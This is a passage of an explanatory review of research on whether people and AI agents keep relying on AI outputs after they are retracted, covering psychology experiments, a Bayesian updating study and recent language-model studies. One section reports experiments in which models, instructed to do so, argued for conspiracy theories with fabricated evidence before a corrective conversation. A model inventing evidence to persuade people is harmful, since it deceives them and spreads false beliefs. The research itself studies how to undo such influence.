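# Do people and AI agents keep acting on AI outputs after they are retracted?

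## What counts as retracting an AI output, and how is lingering reliance measured?

Some AI outputs later turn out to be wrong. A retraction is a notice that people and programs should no longer rely on an earlier output. Lingering reliance is any belief, inference or action that still depends on the output after the retraction has arrived. Psychologists have studied lingering reliance in people for decades, mostly with invented news stories, and call it the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) defines this effect as the finding that retracting information often fails to reverse its influence on people's judgments and inferences. Experiments on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and often work from each other's output, are much more recent.

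Suppose a hospital's facilities manager asks an AI assistant how many air filters the building uses in a year. The assistant answers 2,400, and the manager copies the figure into a budget report. A second AI system, which handles purchasing, reads the report and orders 2,400 filters. The next morning, the assistant withdraws the figure because it had counted every filter twice.

### Four ways to take an answer back

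The assistant might ask the manager to disregard the figure without offering a replacement, which is a bare retraction. Retraction in scientific publishing is similar. The Committee on Publication Ethics, quoted in MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record*, describes it as a way of alerting readers that an article's findings "cannot be relied upon". A bare retraction leaves the underlying question open. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) shows this formally by treating retraction as removing a statement from the evidence without adding its negation. The manager therefore can't rule out that the hospital does use 2,400 filters a year.

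A correction also gives the true figure, 1,200, or explains the double counting. Psychologists call this debunking when it comes after people have encountered the claim and addresses the claim's content. In the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, debunking likewise includes explaining why the claim is wrong, giving accurate information in its place, or both.

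A general warning addresses the source rather than a particular output. "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." gives the manager no more reason to doubt the filter count than to doubt any of the assistant's correct answers. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested that exact warning on readers of a misleading article written with ChatGPT. It also tested an inoculation, a warning given before exposure that explains how a source or technique can mislead. The inoculation lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce their reliance on the article's claims, so measuring only trust would have made it look successful.

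The operator of the assistant could also delete the old answer, or overwrite 2,400 with 1,200, and tell nobody. Anyone who opens the conversation afterwards won't see the error, but the manager who read the figure yesterday won't know it has changed, and neither will the purchasing agent. Scientific publishers treat removal as a last resort. In *Retractions in scientific publishing*, Elsevier reserves it for very rare cases such as defamation or a serious health risk. When it replaces a dangerous article, it links to the corrected version and includes a history of the document.

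Some AI products can, in normal operation, withdraw output after delivering it. In November 2023 Microsoft announced an option for its Azure OpenAI Service that runs content filters alongside the model and sends text immediately, without waiting for the check. If a filter then flags the text, someone may already have read it, or another program may have used it.

### What can outlast the notice

Suppose the manager reads the correction, understands it and believes it. Asked how many filters the hospital uses, the manager now says 1,200. But the manager had also concluded from the earlier figure of 2,400 that the storeroom was too small, and may still think so without remembering why. The budget report still contains the old total, and 2,400 filters are on a truck. The manager no longer believes the withdrawn answer, but an inference, a document and an action still depend on it. It may be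 sensible to leave some of these alone, since sending back 1,200 filters could cost more than storing them.

In experiments, people can remember a correction and still rely on the information it retracted. *Does truth matter to voters?* (2018) recounts one in which Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave participants a report of a liquor-store robbery in which police first suspected Aboriginal Australians and later no longer did. When asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the attackers, some participants answered that the robbers were speaking an Aboriginal language, a detail the report never contained. Most participants could recall the correction when asked about it directly. The leading explanations are that people never fully revise their mental picture of the event, or that they fail to recall the retraction when they need it.

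Some people remember a retraction but still refer to the retracted claim. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) had 365 people read about a warehouse fire in a series of short posts. The posts blamed oil paint and gas cylinders, and for three of the four groups a later post withdrew the claim. In those three groups, 23 to 28 percent of people recalled the correction but still mentioned the paint and cylinders in at least one answer, while 36 to 44 percent recalled it and never mentioned them. The 13 to 20 percent who could not recall the correction should be counted separately, because the continued influence effect concerns people who have taken in the retraction.

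Actions can match beliefs less closely than inferences do. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, put the average correlation between belief and behaviour at 0.17, so belief accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in what people do. They also argue that attitudes and intentions, once formed, can become independent of the belief that produced them, so that correcting the belief no longer changes them. A questionnaire about the filter count would therefore be a poor predictor of what the manager will order next year.

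### Three groups and a fraction

In the usual laboratory task, participants read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event, one at a time, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions...* (2018). An early statement suggests a cause and a later one corrects it. Participants then answer questions that test their memory and others that require inference, such as how someone could have prevented a fire.

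Asking people directly whether they believe a claim repeats it to everyone, including participants who are not supposed to have seen it. Inference questions avoid this, so Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, put them before the belief ratings. Participants may also say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, which is harder to do when the questions are indirect. This problem may be modest, since *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021) cites several studies in which corrections had comparable effects on direct and indirect measures.

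To find out how much influence remains, researchers need three groups, ideally with participants assigned at random. One group never sees the claim, and its mean score is C. Another sees the claim and no retraction, and its mean is U. The last sees the claim and then the retraction, and its mean is R. The residual share is the fraction of the claim's original effect that survives:

residual share = (R − C) / (U − C)

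In an invented example where higher scores mean more reliance on the claim, C = 2, U = 8 and R = 4. The claim raised the score by 6 points, and 2 of those points remain after the retraction, so the residual share is one third. A share of 1 would mean that the retraction did nothing, while 0 would mean that people who had seen the claim and its retraction scored the same as people who had seen neither.

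The share can also be negative, when people who received the retraction rely on the claim less than people who never heard of it. They should rely on it less if they read a well-founded correction, because they then know the claim is false, while people who never heard of an obscure claim can only guess. A bare retraction gives no reason to think the claim is false, so in that case the share should be 0.

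The table gives group differences for false claims in published experiments, and the residual shares that follow from them. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of about 300 people each. Participants formed an impression of a fictitious man, John, from 27 statements about his behaviour, one of them damning. Some participants later saw the damning statement retracted, and a control group read a neutral statement in its place. In their second experiment, Ecker and colleagues showed 939 people obscure claims, with or without a fact-check marked "FALSE", and tested them either at once or a week later. Most of the differences in likability are negative because John's misdeeds make him less likable.

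| Experiment | Measure | U − C | R − C | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickelberg and colleagues, John has an affair | inference | 3.69 | 0.23 | 6% |
| | likability | −0.74 | −0.15 | 20% |
| Same, John kicks his dog | inference | 4.22 | 0.49 | 12% |
| | likability | −1.51 | −0.31 | 21% |
| Same, John fells a neighbour's tree | inference | 3.74 | 0.02 | 1% |
| | likability | −0.69 | 0.08 | −12% |
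| Ecker and colleagues, tested at once | inference | 0.21 | −1.52 | −724% |
| Same, tested after a week | inference | 0.50 | −0.03 | −6% |

In the dog experiment, the residual share is nearly twice as large for likability as for inference, so it depends on the measure as well as the retraction. The affair experiment shows why null results need careful interpretation. Its residual share for likability is almost the same as in the dog experiment, yet only the dog experiment found statistical evidence of continued influence. The affair had initially changed likability only half as much, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. A further test could not establish that the remaining effect was negligible. The figure of −724 percent is not useful because seeing the claims had barely changed the answers people gave straight away, and dividing by a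 number close to zero gives an almost arbitrary result. In such cases it is better to report the differences themselves.

The rows from Ecker and colleagues also show why reliance should be measured more than once. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had never seen the false claims scored 5.01. People who had seen the claims and then fact-checks stating plainly that they were false scored 3.49 about a minute later and 4.98 after a week. The immediate test alone would suggest that the correction had more than undone the claims, but a week later its recipients reasoned much like people who had seen neither. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025), belief in corrected headlines also rose again between an immediate and a delayed test under every correction format, though it stayed below belief in uncorrected headlines.

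Without a never-exposed group, a study can't show how much of the effect lingers. If U = 8 and R = 4, the retraction halved the score, but half the effect lingers only if people who never saw the claim would have scored 0. If they would also have scored 4, none of it does. Connor Desai and Reimers had no such group, so they hesitate to say that their corrections failed to eliminate the effect. This matters most in their second experiment, where 65 percent of the people who read about the fire and received a plain correction recalled the correction and still mentioned the withdrawn cause, compared with 27 percent in the first. The groups had only about 20 people each, and the new version of the report listed flammable substances among the usual causes of industrial fires. Some readers might therefore have blamed something flammable even without seeing the false claim. The researchers think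 their scoring rules made that unlikely, but they had no baseline to check it against.

### How a retraction reaches a language model

The same design works for an AI system. Researchers run a task without the faulty output, with it, and with it followed by a retraction. They can start the same model fresh each time, which they can't do with a person who has already read the output.

A language model produces each output from its context, the text it is given, which includes the earlier turns of the conversation. When a retraction arrives, the system usually adds it to the end of that text and leaves the old claim in place, along with anything the model wrote based on it. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a model reads some evidence and answers a question, then receives a notice withdrawing part of the evidence and answers again, with the whole exchange, including its first answer, still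 in the context. They contrast this with a symbolic reasoning program, which deletes the withdrawn premise and recomputes what follows from the rest. A language model has to match the notice to the right passage and disregard text that is still there, and it is not guaranteed to work through the remaining evidence again.

Many agents also have a memory, where they store text or records to read back in later steps or sessions. If the purchasing agent has saved a note that the hospital needs 2,400 filters a year, a retraction that appears only in the manager's conversation won't change that note. Next year the agent may read the note into a new context that doesn't mention the retraction. Deleting the note would remove the figure, but not a delivery schedule that the agent had worked out from it and saved elsewhere.

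### Keeping too much and dropping too much

A retraction can also cause the opposite of lingering reliance, over-retraction, in which a person or a model gives up a conclusion because one reason for it was retracted, even though other evidence still supports it. Say the manager had decided to change suppliers, partly because of the large volume and partly because the present supplier always delivers late. If the late deliveries were reason enough on their own, the decision should stand even after the filter count is retracted.

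Language models often change an answer when a withdrawal gives them no reason to. On a simple selection task, the ten models that Park and colleagues tested averaged 93.1 percent accuracy when a withdrawal should have changed the answer, but 46.7 percent when the answer should have stayed the same. The residual share alone cannot reveal this problem. A purchasing agent that cancelled every open order whenever any retraction arrived would show no lingering reliance, even though the hospital would run out of filters. A fair test therefore needs cases in which the answer should not change. Park and colleagues derived two withdrawals from each starting case, one that overturns the answer and one that does not.

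## Why do people keep using information they know has been withdrawn?

Many experiments on the continued influence effect use the same invented story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in a 1988 study. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert then adapted it for a series of experiments, and their 1994 journal article became the standard reference.

### The warehouse fire

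Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire investigation, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports that cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders had been in a closet before the fire. The same investigator later corrects this and says the closet was empty. One group read the correction on the next page, and another read it as the twelfth message. A control group read in the fifth message that the closet was empty, and never read about paint or cylinders.

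The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the messages. Ten more required the students to make inferences, with questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" The last two asked whether the students had noticed any corrections or contradictions. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers that implied flammable materials had been stored carelessly.

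The control group averaged 1.3 such answers. Students who read the correction straight away averaged 4.0 and those who read it late averaged 3.5, a difference that was not significant. Everyone in the late group recalled the correction, as did 91 percent of the immediate group, and leaving out the students who did not recall it did not change the pattern.

The immediate group is more surprising because these students learned that the closet was empty before they read anything about explosions or fumes. Students in the late group could have linked the explosions to the gas cylinders as they read and then failed to undo the link, much as the hospital manager might keep thinking that the storeroom is too small. Johnson and Seifert could not observe when students made each inference, but they think students in the immediate group were probably drawing new conclusions from a claim they already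 knew was wrong.

That experiment had no group that read the claim without a correction, so it can't show how much the correction achieved. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) included such a group. Students who read the uncorrected claim averaged 3.88 answers implying flammable materials, and students who also read the correction averaged 3.40. A comparison group, who read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold the paint and cylinders, averaged 1.13. The residual share is (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13), or 83 percent, and the corrected group did not differ significantly from the uncorrected one. But when the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13 percent of all the students blamed the paint and cylinders.

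In a second experiment, with 81 students, one group read the correction and then learned that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which suggested arson. The table gives the average number of answers or mentions per student.

| What the students read | Answers implying flammable materials | Answers implying arson | Direct mentions of paint or cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
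| Claim, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Claim, then correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Claim, then correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, never the claim | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction said the closet had been empty, which left the fire without a cause. On its own, it made almost no difference. When students had another cause available, they relied on the withdrawn one much less, but they still mentioned the paint and cylinders almost as often as students who had read no correction. Those mentions include ones in the written summaries, so some students may just have been retelling the reports, though without adding that the closet had been empty.

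A recent attempt to repeat the basic experiment found a smaller effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, ran a French version online with 44 people. Participants answered six inference questions by dividing ten points among four possible answers to each. People who had read the claim and its correction gave the withdrawn explanation 21.7 of the 60 points, while the control group gave it 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would produce. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 study, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

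The story itself may also exaggerate the effect. Connor Desai (2018), in *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, points out that the messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which all fit burning paint and exploding cylinders. A careful reader could reasonably suspect that the correction was the mistake. When asked what caused the explosions, readers may also assume that the answer is in the messages, where the withdrawn claim is the only candidate. In two online versions of the experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers gave a control group the correction without the original claim. This group read about the paint and cylinders only in the message saying that the closet had been empty, but mentioned these items as often as people who had read both messages. Connor Desai and Reimers took this as a sign that even a mention inside a correction can influence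 people. Laurent and colleagues object that people might have thought of flammable materials anyway, and that equal scores could just as well mean that the correction had worked.

### Competing explanations

Johnson and Seifert propose that readers build a mental model of an event in which each part helps to explain the others. Gas cylinders explain the explosions, so removing them leaves a gap, and people may prefer a complete account with an error to a correct but incomplete one. If so, people should keep using a withdrawn claim when it explains something but not when it was incidental, and giving them another cause should help them stop. Both predictions held in the 1993 experiments. Of the students who read about the shop across the street, 80 percent could say what it sold, but they seldom used this to explain the fire. On this account, an AI assistant leaves a bigger gap when it retracts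 a wrong explanation of why a boiler failed than when it retracts a filter count.

Brain imaging also provides some evidence. In a 2017 study by Gordon and colleagues that Connor Desai reviews, people listened to short news reports in a scanner. Regions associated with building a connected account were less active when a piece of information served as a retraction than when the same information did not. However, the benefit of an alternative cause is weaker evidence for the gap than it looks, because arson also gives people something else to remember when asked about the fire.

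Memory researchers think the failure happens when people recall the claim. On their account, the claim and its retraction both stay in memory, but a question about explosions reminds people of the gas cylinders without reminding them that there were none. People then have to make an effort to recall the retraction and connect it to the claim. If this is right, people should rely on retracted claims more after a delay, and older people should do so more because they find this kind of recall harder. Connor Desai describes a 2017 study by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky that found both effects for myths the researchers had corrected.

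The memory account also predicts that warning people should help. Scientific American's *Lingering Lies* describes an experiment in which students read about a bus accident involving elderly passengers, then learned that the passengers were not elderly. Students warned about the continued influence effect were less likely to rely on the passengers' supposed age, but some still agreed that the passengers' frailty had made it hard to leave the bus. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about the effect worked better than a general reminder that people don't always check facts before publishing them.

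Simple forgetting can't fully explain why people keep using withdrawn information, though. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) showed people mock social media posts about fictional politicians. Some politicians faced an accusation of misconduct that the next post refuted with facts, and others faced no accusation. Participants rated the wrongly accused candidates lower than those never accused, even immediately after reading the refutation, when they had hardly had time to forget it. The difference remained when the researchers counted only candidates whose posts the participant later recognized correctly. Recognizing a refutation on a screen is easier than recalling it unprompted, so a subtler failure of recall remains possible.

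People might keep relying on a withdrawn claim because it feels familiar, even if they don't specifically remember it. A statement is easier to process when they have seen it before, and they may take that ease as a sign that it is true. If this were the main cause, repeating a false claim should always increase its influence, even when the repetition is part of a correction. Connor Desai reviews mixed evidence. In one experiment, repeating the false claim several times increased its continued influence. In another, corrections worked best when they explicitly reminded readers of the claim they were correcting, possibly because readers then noticed the conflict between the two.

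People may also distrust the retraction or whoever issued it. If so, they should rely on a withdrawn claim to the extent that they find it more credible than the retraction. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work on reasoning about causes in which excluding people who had forgotten the retraction did not change the withdrawn claim's influence, but that influence was notably larger among people who said they did not believe the retraction. Trust in the original source also matters. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, found that revealing a source's conflict of interest reduced reliance on their claim, even when nobody said the claim was false.

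Under this explanation, unlike the others, people may not be making a mistake. In an experiment by Kassin and Sommers, which Connor Desai recounts, mock jurors were told to disregard a wiretap recording, either because it was inaudible or because the police had obtained it illegally. Those told it was inaudible convicted no more often than jurors who had never learned of it, and half as often as those told it was obtained illegally. An illegally obtained recording can still be accurate, so jurors in the last group had a reason to keep believing it.

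### A retraction with a known value

In a story about a fire, all of these causes can operate at once, and nobody can say exactly how much a retraction should reduce belief. In *Retractions* (first circulated as *Learning versus Unlearning*), the economists Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis designed a task in which the right answer can be calculated with arithmetic.

A computer picks a "truth ball", which is equally likely to be blue or yellow, and puts it in a box with two blue and two yellow "noise balls". Participants estimate the probability that the truth ball is blue. The computer draws a ball, shows participants its colour but not whether it is the truth ball or a noise ball, and puts it back. After two draws, the computer either draws again or picks one of the earlier draws at random and reveals which kind of ball it was. Learning that it was a noise ball is a bare retraction, because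 it removes the draw's colour as evidence without showing that the truth ball is the opposite colour.

Suppose the first draw is blue. If the truth ball is blue, three of the five balls in the box are blue, and if it is yellow, only two are. A blue draw is therefore 3/2 times as likely when the truth ball is blue. A Bayesian, meaning someone who updates beliefs according to probability theory, multiplies the odds by this ratio each time a blue ball appears:

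before any draw: odds 1 to 1, probability 50 percent

after one blue draw: odds 3 to 2, probability 60 percent

after two blue draws: odds 9 to 4, probability 69 percent

Now the computer reveals that the first draw was a noise ball. If the truth ball is yellow, this was bound to be so, since every blue ball in the box is then noise. If the truth ball is blue, only two of the three blue balls are noise, so the chance was 2/3. The Bayesian multiplies the odds by 2/3:

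9/4 × 2/3 = 3/2, or 60 percent

This is the belief that one blue draw would have produced, so the retraction has completely undone the first draw. A new yellow draw would have had the same effect, because a yellow ball is 2/3 as likely to be drawn when the truth ball is blue as when it is yellow. A Bayesian should therefore change their belief by the same amount after the retraction of a blue draw as after a new yellow draw.

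People don't fully return to their earlier beliefs after a retraction. In the main version of the experiment, 366 participants played 32 rounds each and could earn more by reporting their beliefs accurately. A new draw moved their estimates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and an equivalent retraction moved them 3.7 points less. Their estimates after a retraction also differed by 3.2 points from those they gave when the withdrawn draw had never happened. In the example above, someone at 69 percent who makes half of the proper adjustment would stop at about 65 percent instead of returning to 60.

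Gonçalves and colleagues prove that a broad class of departures from Bayesian updating would affect the retraction and the equivalent draw equally. These include a general slowness to update and confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already thinks. The gap between how people respond to the retraction and to the draw must therefore come from something about retractions themselves.

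Most of the psychologists' explanations do not apply here. The screen showed the earlier draws and marked the withdrawn one as noise, so participants did not have to remember either. The retraction did not leave a story without a cause. Participants had no evident reason to distrust the computer or to prefer one colour over the other. People surely do sometimes cling to false claims that suit their politics or self-image, but this result shows that they can fail to adjust fully without any such motive. A hospital manager who doesn't care how many filters the building uses might still adjust too little when the figure changes.

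The economists think that retractions are harder to process. The colour of a ball bears directly on the question, but to use the message "That draw was noise", the participant has to go back to the draw, note its colour and work out what to believe without it. In line with this, participants took longer over retractions than over equivalent draws, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They also adjusted more fully when the computer retracted the most recent draw, because they could then return to their previous estimate. The shortfall persisted when participants reported a belief only at the end of each round, so it does not depend on their having already committed to an answer.

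The result depends on the computer choosing at random which draw to check. If it only ever revealed noise balls, the correct probability after two blue draws and a retraction of the first would be 67 percent rather than 60, since the computer might have skipped the second draw because it was the truth ball. A perfect Bayesian would then seem to be still influenced by the retracted draw. Outside the laboratory, people usually issue retractions because they have looked for errors and found one, so some apparent reliance on retracted information may be a sensible response to the information that was checked and not retracted. Gonçalves and colleagues report broadly similar results from an ongoing experiment with selective retractions like these, though they caution against comparing the two directly.

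### When the influence disappears

People sometimes discard a retracted claim completely, most often in experiments on impressions of a person. Mickelberg and colleagues review several of these experiments. In one, by Ecker and Rodricks, participants read a list of mostly unremarkable things a university student had done, along with a claim that he had slapped his girlfriend. When the researchers retracted the claim, participants judged him as though they had never read it.

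One possible reason is that the slap explained nothing else on the list, so removing it left no gap. Mickelberg and several colleagues tested this in four earlier experiments by adding a related detail. For instance, participants who read that John had an affair with his best friend's wife also read that someone had seen him with her in a hotel lobby. The retraction still worked completely. But these participants rated John repeatedly as the statements appeared, and other research suggests that repeated ratings make people give more weight to what they read last, which here favoured the retraction. When people give a single rating at the end, early information tends to count for more.

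The three newer experiments therefore asked for ratings only at the end, as the warehouse-fire studies do. The claim about the dog now showed continued influence, which it had not shown with repeated ratings. The other two claims showed none, so the timing of the ratings can't be the whole explanation. Across all three, the average effect on John's likability was not distinguishable from zero.

Some studies do find that withdrawn information keeps affecting people's impressions of others. Mickelberg and colleagues describe a study by Thorson in which a false report that a politician had taken donations from a convicted felon still lowered opinions of the politician after it was corrected, but only among supporters of the opposing party. In another study, people kept judging a patient more negatively because of a withdrawn diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression. Both claims may have matched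 what participants already believed about a group, whereas John and the university student didn't belong to a group that participants were likely to have strong views about.

However, the effect may not require prior beliefs of this kind. Cohen and colleagues gave few signs of which party their politicians belonged to, and participants' political orientation made no difference to the effect. The effect was about 0.5 standard deviations immediately after the posts and about 0.27 both half an hour and two days later. Each participant judged many candidates, some wrongly accused and some never accused, and each of the two experiments analysed more than 400 people. The experiments about John were smaller and had each participant judge only one man, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.27 standard deviations.

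Results are similarly uneven for stories about events. Connor Desai tested several scenarios besides the fire, found that retracted information continued to influence people in some but not others, and concluded that researchers had generalized from a small and unrepresentative set of stories.

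## Do people stop believing an AI's false claim once it is corrected?

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the false claims themselves. More recent experiments use claims produced by AI in a ChatGPT article, chatbot conversations and deepfakes (AI-generated videos that seem to show people saying or doing things they never did). The results differ widely. In one experiment, about 90 percent of the claim's influence remained after a notice. In another, people ended up believing the claim less than they had before the AI argued for it.

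### An article by ChatGPT

Spearing and colleagues tested the standard ChatGPT disclaimer using an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article and the researchers edited it. They chose the topic because people in a pilot test tended to have heard of the theory without knowing its details or holding firm views on it.

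In the first experiment, 603 American adults read one article each. A control group read about the retirement of a fictional radio host, and everyone else read the economics article. One group saw it attributed to a human author, "Alex Kennedy", and four groups saw it attributed to ChatGPT. Of those four, one read only the article and another read the disclaimer after it. A third read a passage about the strengths of AI systems before the article. The fourth read an inoculation before the article, which explained that these systems pick up human biases and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate information.

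After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements, for example that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would benefit all of society. The article clearly raised agreement, with no significant difference between the human name and ChatGPT's. None of the three added texts significantly changed the article's influence.

The second experiment had 620 new participants and a new article that contained seven arguments with made-up evidence. One argument cited research that a Professor Michael Roberts had presented at an international conference, though neither the professor nor the conference exists. The control group read only a few neutral sentences about economics. Two groups read the full article without intervention, one under Kennedy's name and the other under ChatGPT's. The other three saw ChatGPT's name and received an inoculation, a debunking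 or both.

The new inoculation nearly described the trick in the article. It warned that AI tools can invent statistics, quotes and studies and attribute them to fake experts. The debunking, a 77-word note after the article, stated that a fact-check had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect. It also listed common criticisms of the theory, such as that it mostly benefits the wealthy.

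The residual shares in the table are estimates from the paper's test statistics. When groups are about the same size, the difference between two group means is proportional to the square root of F, the statistic that compares them. For the debunking, F was 12.05 in the comparison with the control group, and for the article without any intervention it was 37.51:

residual share ≈ √12.05 / √37.51 = 57%

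| Experiment | What people received | Less reliance than with no intervention? | More reliance than the control group? | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclaimer | no (p = .638) | yes | 90% |
| 1 | Inoculation | no (p = .603) | yes | 89% |
| 2 | Inoculation | no (p = .071) | yes | 70% |
| 2 | Debunking | yes (p = .008) | yes | 57% |
| 2 | Inoculation and debunking | yes (p < .001) | not significantly (p = .142) | 24% |

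The experiment gives moderately good evidence that the disclaimer has no effect. Spearing and colleagues calculated that the data were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor of almost six).

Debunking reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations, less than half the average of 0.82 that the researchers cite from a meta-analysis of corrections. They suggest that the note was less effective because it did not address all seven arguments. It may not have worked better than the inoculation. The effect of debunking was statistically significant and that of inoculation narrowly missed significance, but the researchers found no significant difference when they compared the two directly (p = .41).

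Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but their evidence is weak. They rely on finding no significant difference between the combination group and the control group. The Bayes factor was 2.11, so the data were only about twice as likely if no influence remained as if some did. The estimated difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and an experiment with roughly 100 people in each group would detect a true difference of that size only about three times in ten. If we treat the article's full effect as known, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of it that remained runs from about −8 to 56 percent. The combination worked better than either part alone, though its advantage over debunking alone was only just significant (p = .047).

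The researchers suggest that inoculated readers distrusted the article but didn't know enough economics to find its errors, which the debunking then pointed out. This would explain why a warning about invented experts did so little against an article that cited one. Readers may also have thought they would notice any false information themselves, or found the debunking more convincing because they already distrusted the source.

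### A conversation to undo a conversation

Spearing and colleagues' participants only read a finished article, but participants in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) talked with a language model. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. To take part, they had to rate its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it. In three of the four studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

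Everyone who heard the case for the theory then received a correction. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed they understood it. Next they talked to a new copy of the model, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards they rated the theory a third time.

The first study, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The second, with 814 people, used the standard version, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. The table shows how many points belief changed on the 100-point scale among people who heard the case for the theory.

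| Model | Change after the persuasion | Change after the correction | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.81 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.20 |

The first two changes in each row don't add up exactly to the third. They are off by 0.2 and 0.3 points, probably because Costello and colleagues adjusted the first change for people's starting beliefs but compared raw ratings for the other two. In both studies, final belief was significantly below the starting level.

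One participant in the second study thought the government might be spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in this at 49. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o supported the idea with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the model explained in the corrective conversation that the trails are contrails. Few people's ratings changed this much, but average ratings also rose and then fell.

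The reversal also occurred in the fourth study, which used four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to support it, and lowered belief by 14 points. GPT-4o delivered all the corrections, so an older model could undo the persuasion of newer ones.

Neither study included people who were never exposed to the false claim, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something else. If people's starting beliefs stand in for such a group, the residual shares are −43 percent in the first study and −27 percent in the second, meaning that belief ended lower than it started. This doesn't prove that corrections leave nothing behind, because the corrective conversation gave people reasons to reject the theory as well as reasons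 to disregard what the first model had told them. A fairer comparison is with people who only heard the case against the theory. In the first study, their belief fell by 12.1 points, about 6 points more than the net fall among people whom the AI had misled and then corrected. In the second study, the difference was nearly 10 points.

Some of that difference could be lingering influence. It could also arise because the model in the corrective conversation had to rebut particular claims, while the model arguing against the theory had to make the strongest case it could. People in the corrective conversation had also just learned that an AI might have lied to them, so they may have trusted the second AI less.

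In the fourth study, both groups had a corrective conversation, including the people whom the model had argued out of the theory. Their belief in it stayed lower after they heard which of the model's claims were false. This may well have been the right response, avoiding over-retraction, because the theories were overwhelmingly false and other evidence against them remained.

The researchers corrected every group that heard the case for a theory, because they did not want to send people home with false beliefs, so we cannot tell how much belief would have fallen without a correction. Forgetting is unlikely to explain a fall of 19 points within minutes, but answering the same question for the third time could have contributed. People had also just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims, which made it fairly obvious what the researchers hoped to find. Costello and colleagues cite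 evidence that participants in online experiments seldom change their answers to please researchers, but it may not apply to people who have just acknowledged a deception in writing.

The researchers also measured the correction's effect only on the belief it addressed. In an exploratory analysis, the persuasion had slightly raised belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation never mentioned, but the researchers did not measure those beliefs again after the correction. In the fourth study, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the first conversation, and persuasion in favour of a theory changed their posts much less than their beliefs. They wrote no posts after the correction, so the correction could have changed their ratings without changing what they would tell others.

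### Videos with a warning

In three preregistered experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that people still used a video as evidence after learning that it was fake. The experiments tested labelling rather than retraction, because the warning appeared before the video and viewers had no chance to accept the video as real and then revise their beliefs.

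The first two experiments used a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the deepfake version, software had replaced the actor's face with another man's. A control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. Some viewers first read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 for "definitely not" to +3 for "definitely yes", with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answer.

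The second experiment had 275 participants in seven groups.

| Video | Warning | Mean rating of guilt | Judged him guilty and cited the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission covered by noise | none | −0.29 | 10% |
| Deepfake | none | 2.14 | 86% |
| Deepfake | general | 0.73 | 62% |
| Deepfake | specific | 0.62 | 47% |
| Real | none | 2.18 | 90% |
| Real | general | 1.49 | 82% |
| Real | specific (false) | 1.29 | 66% |

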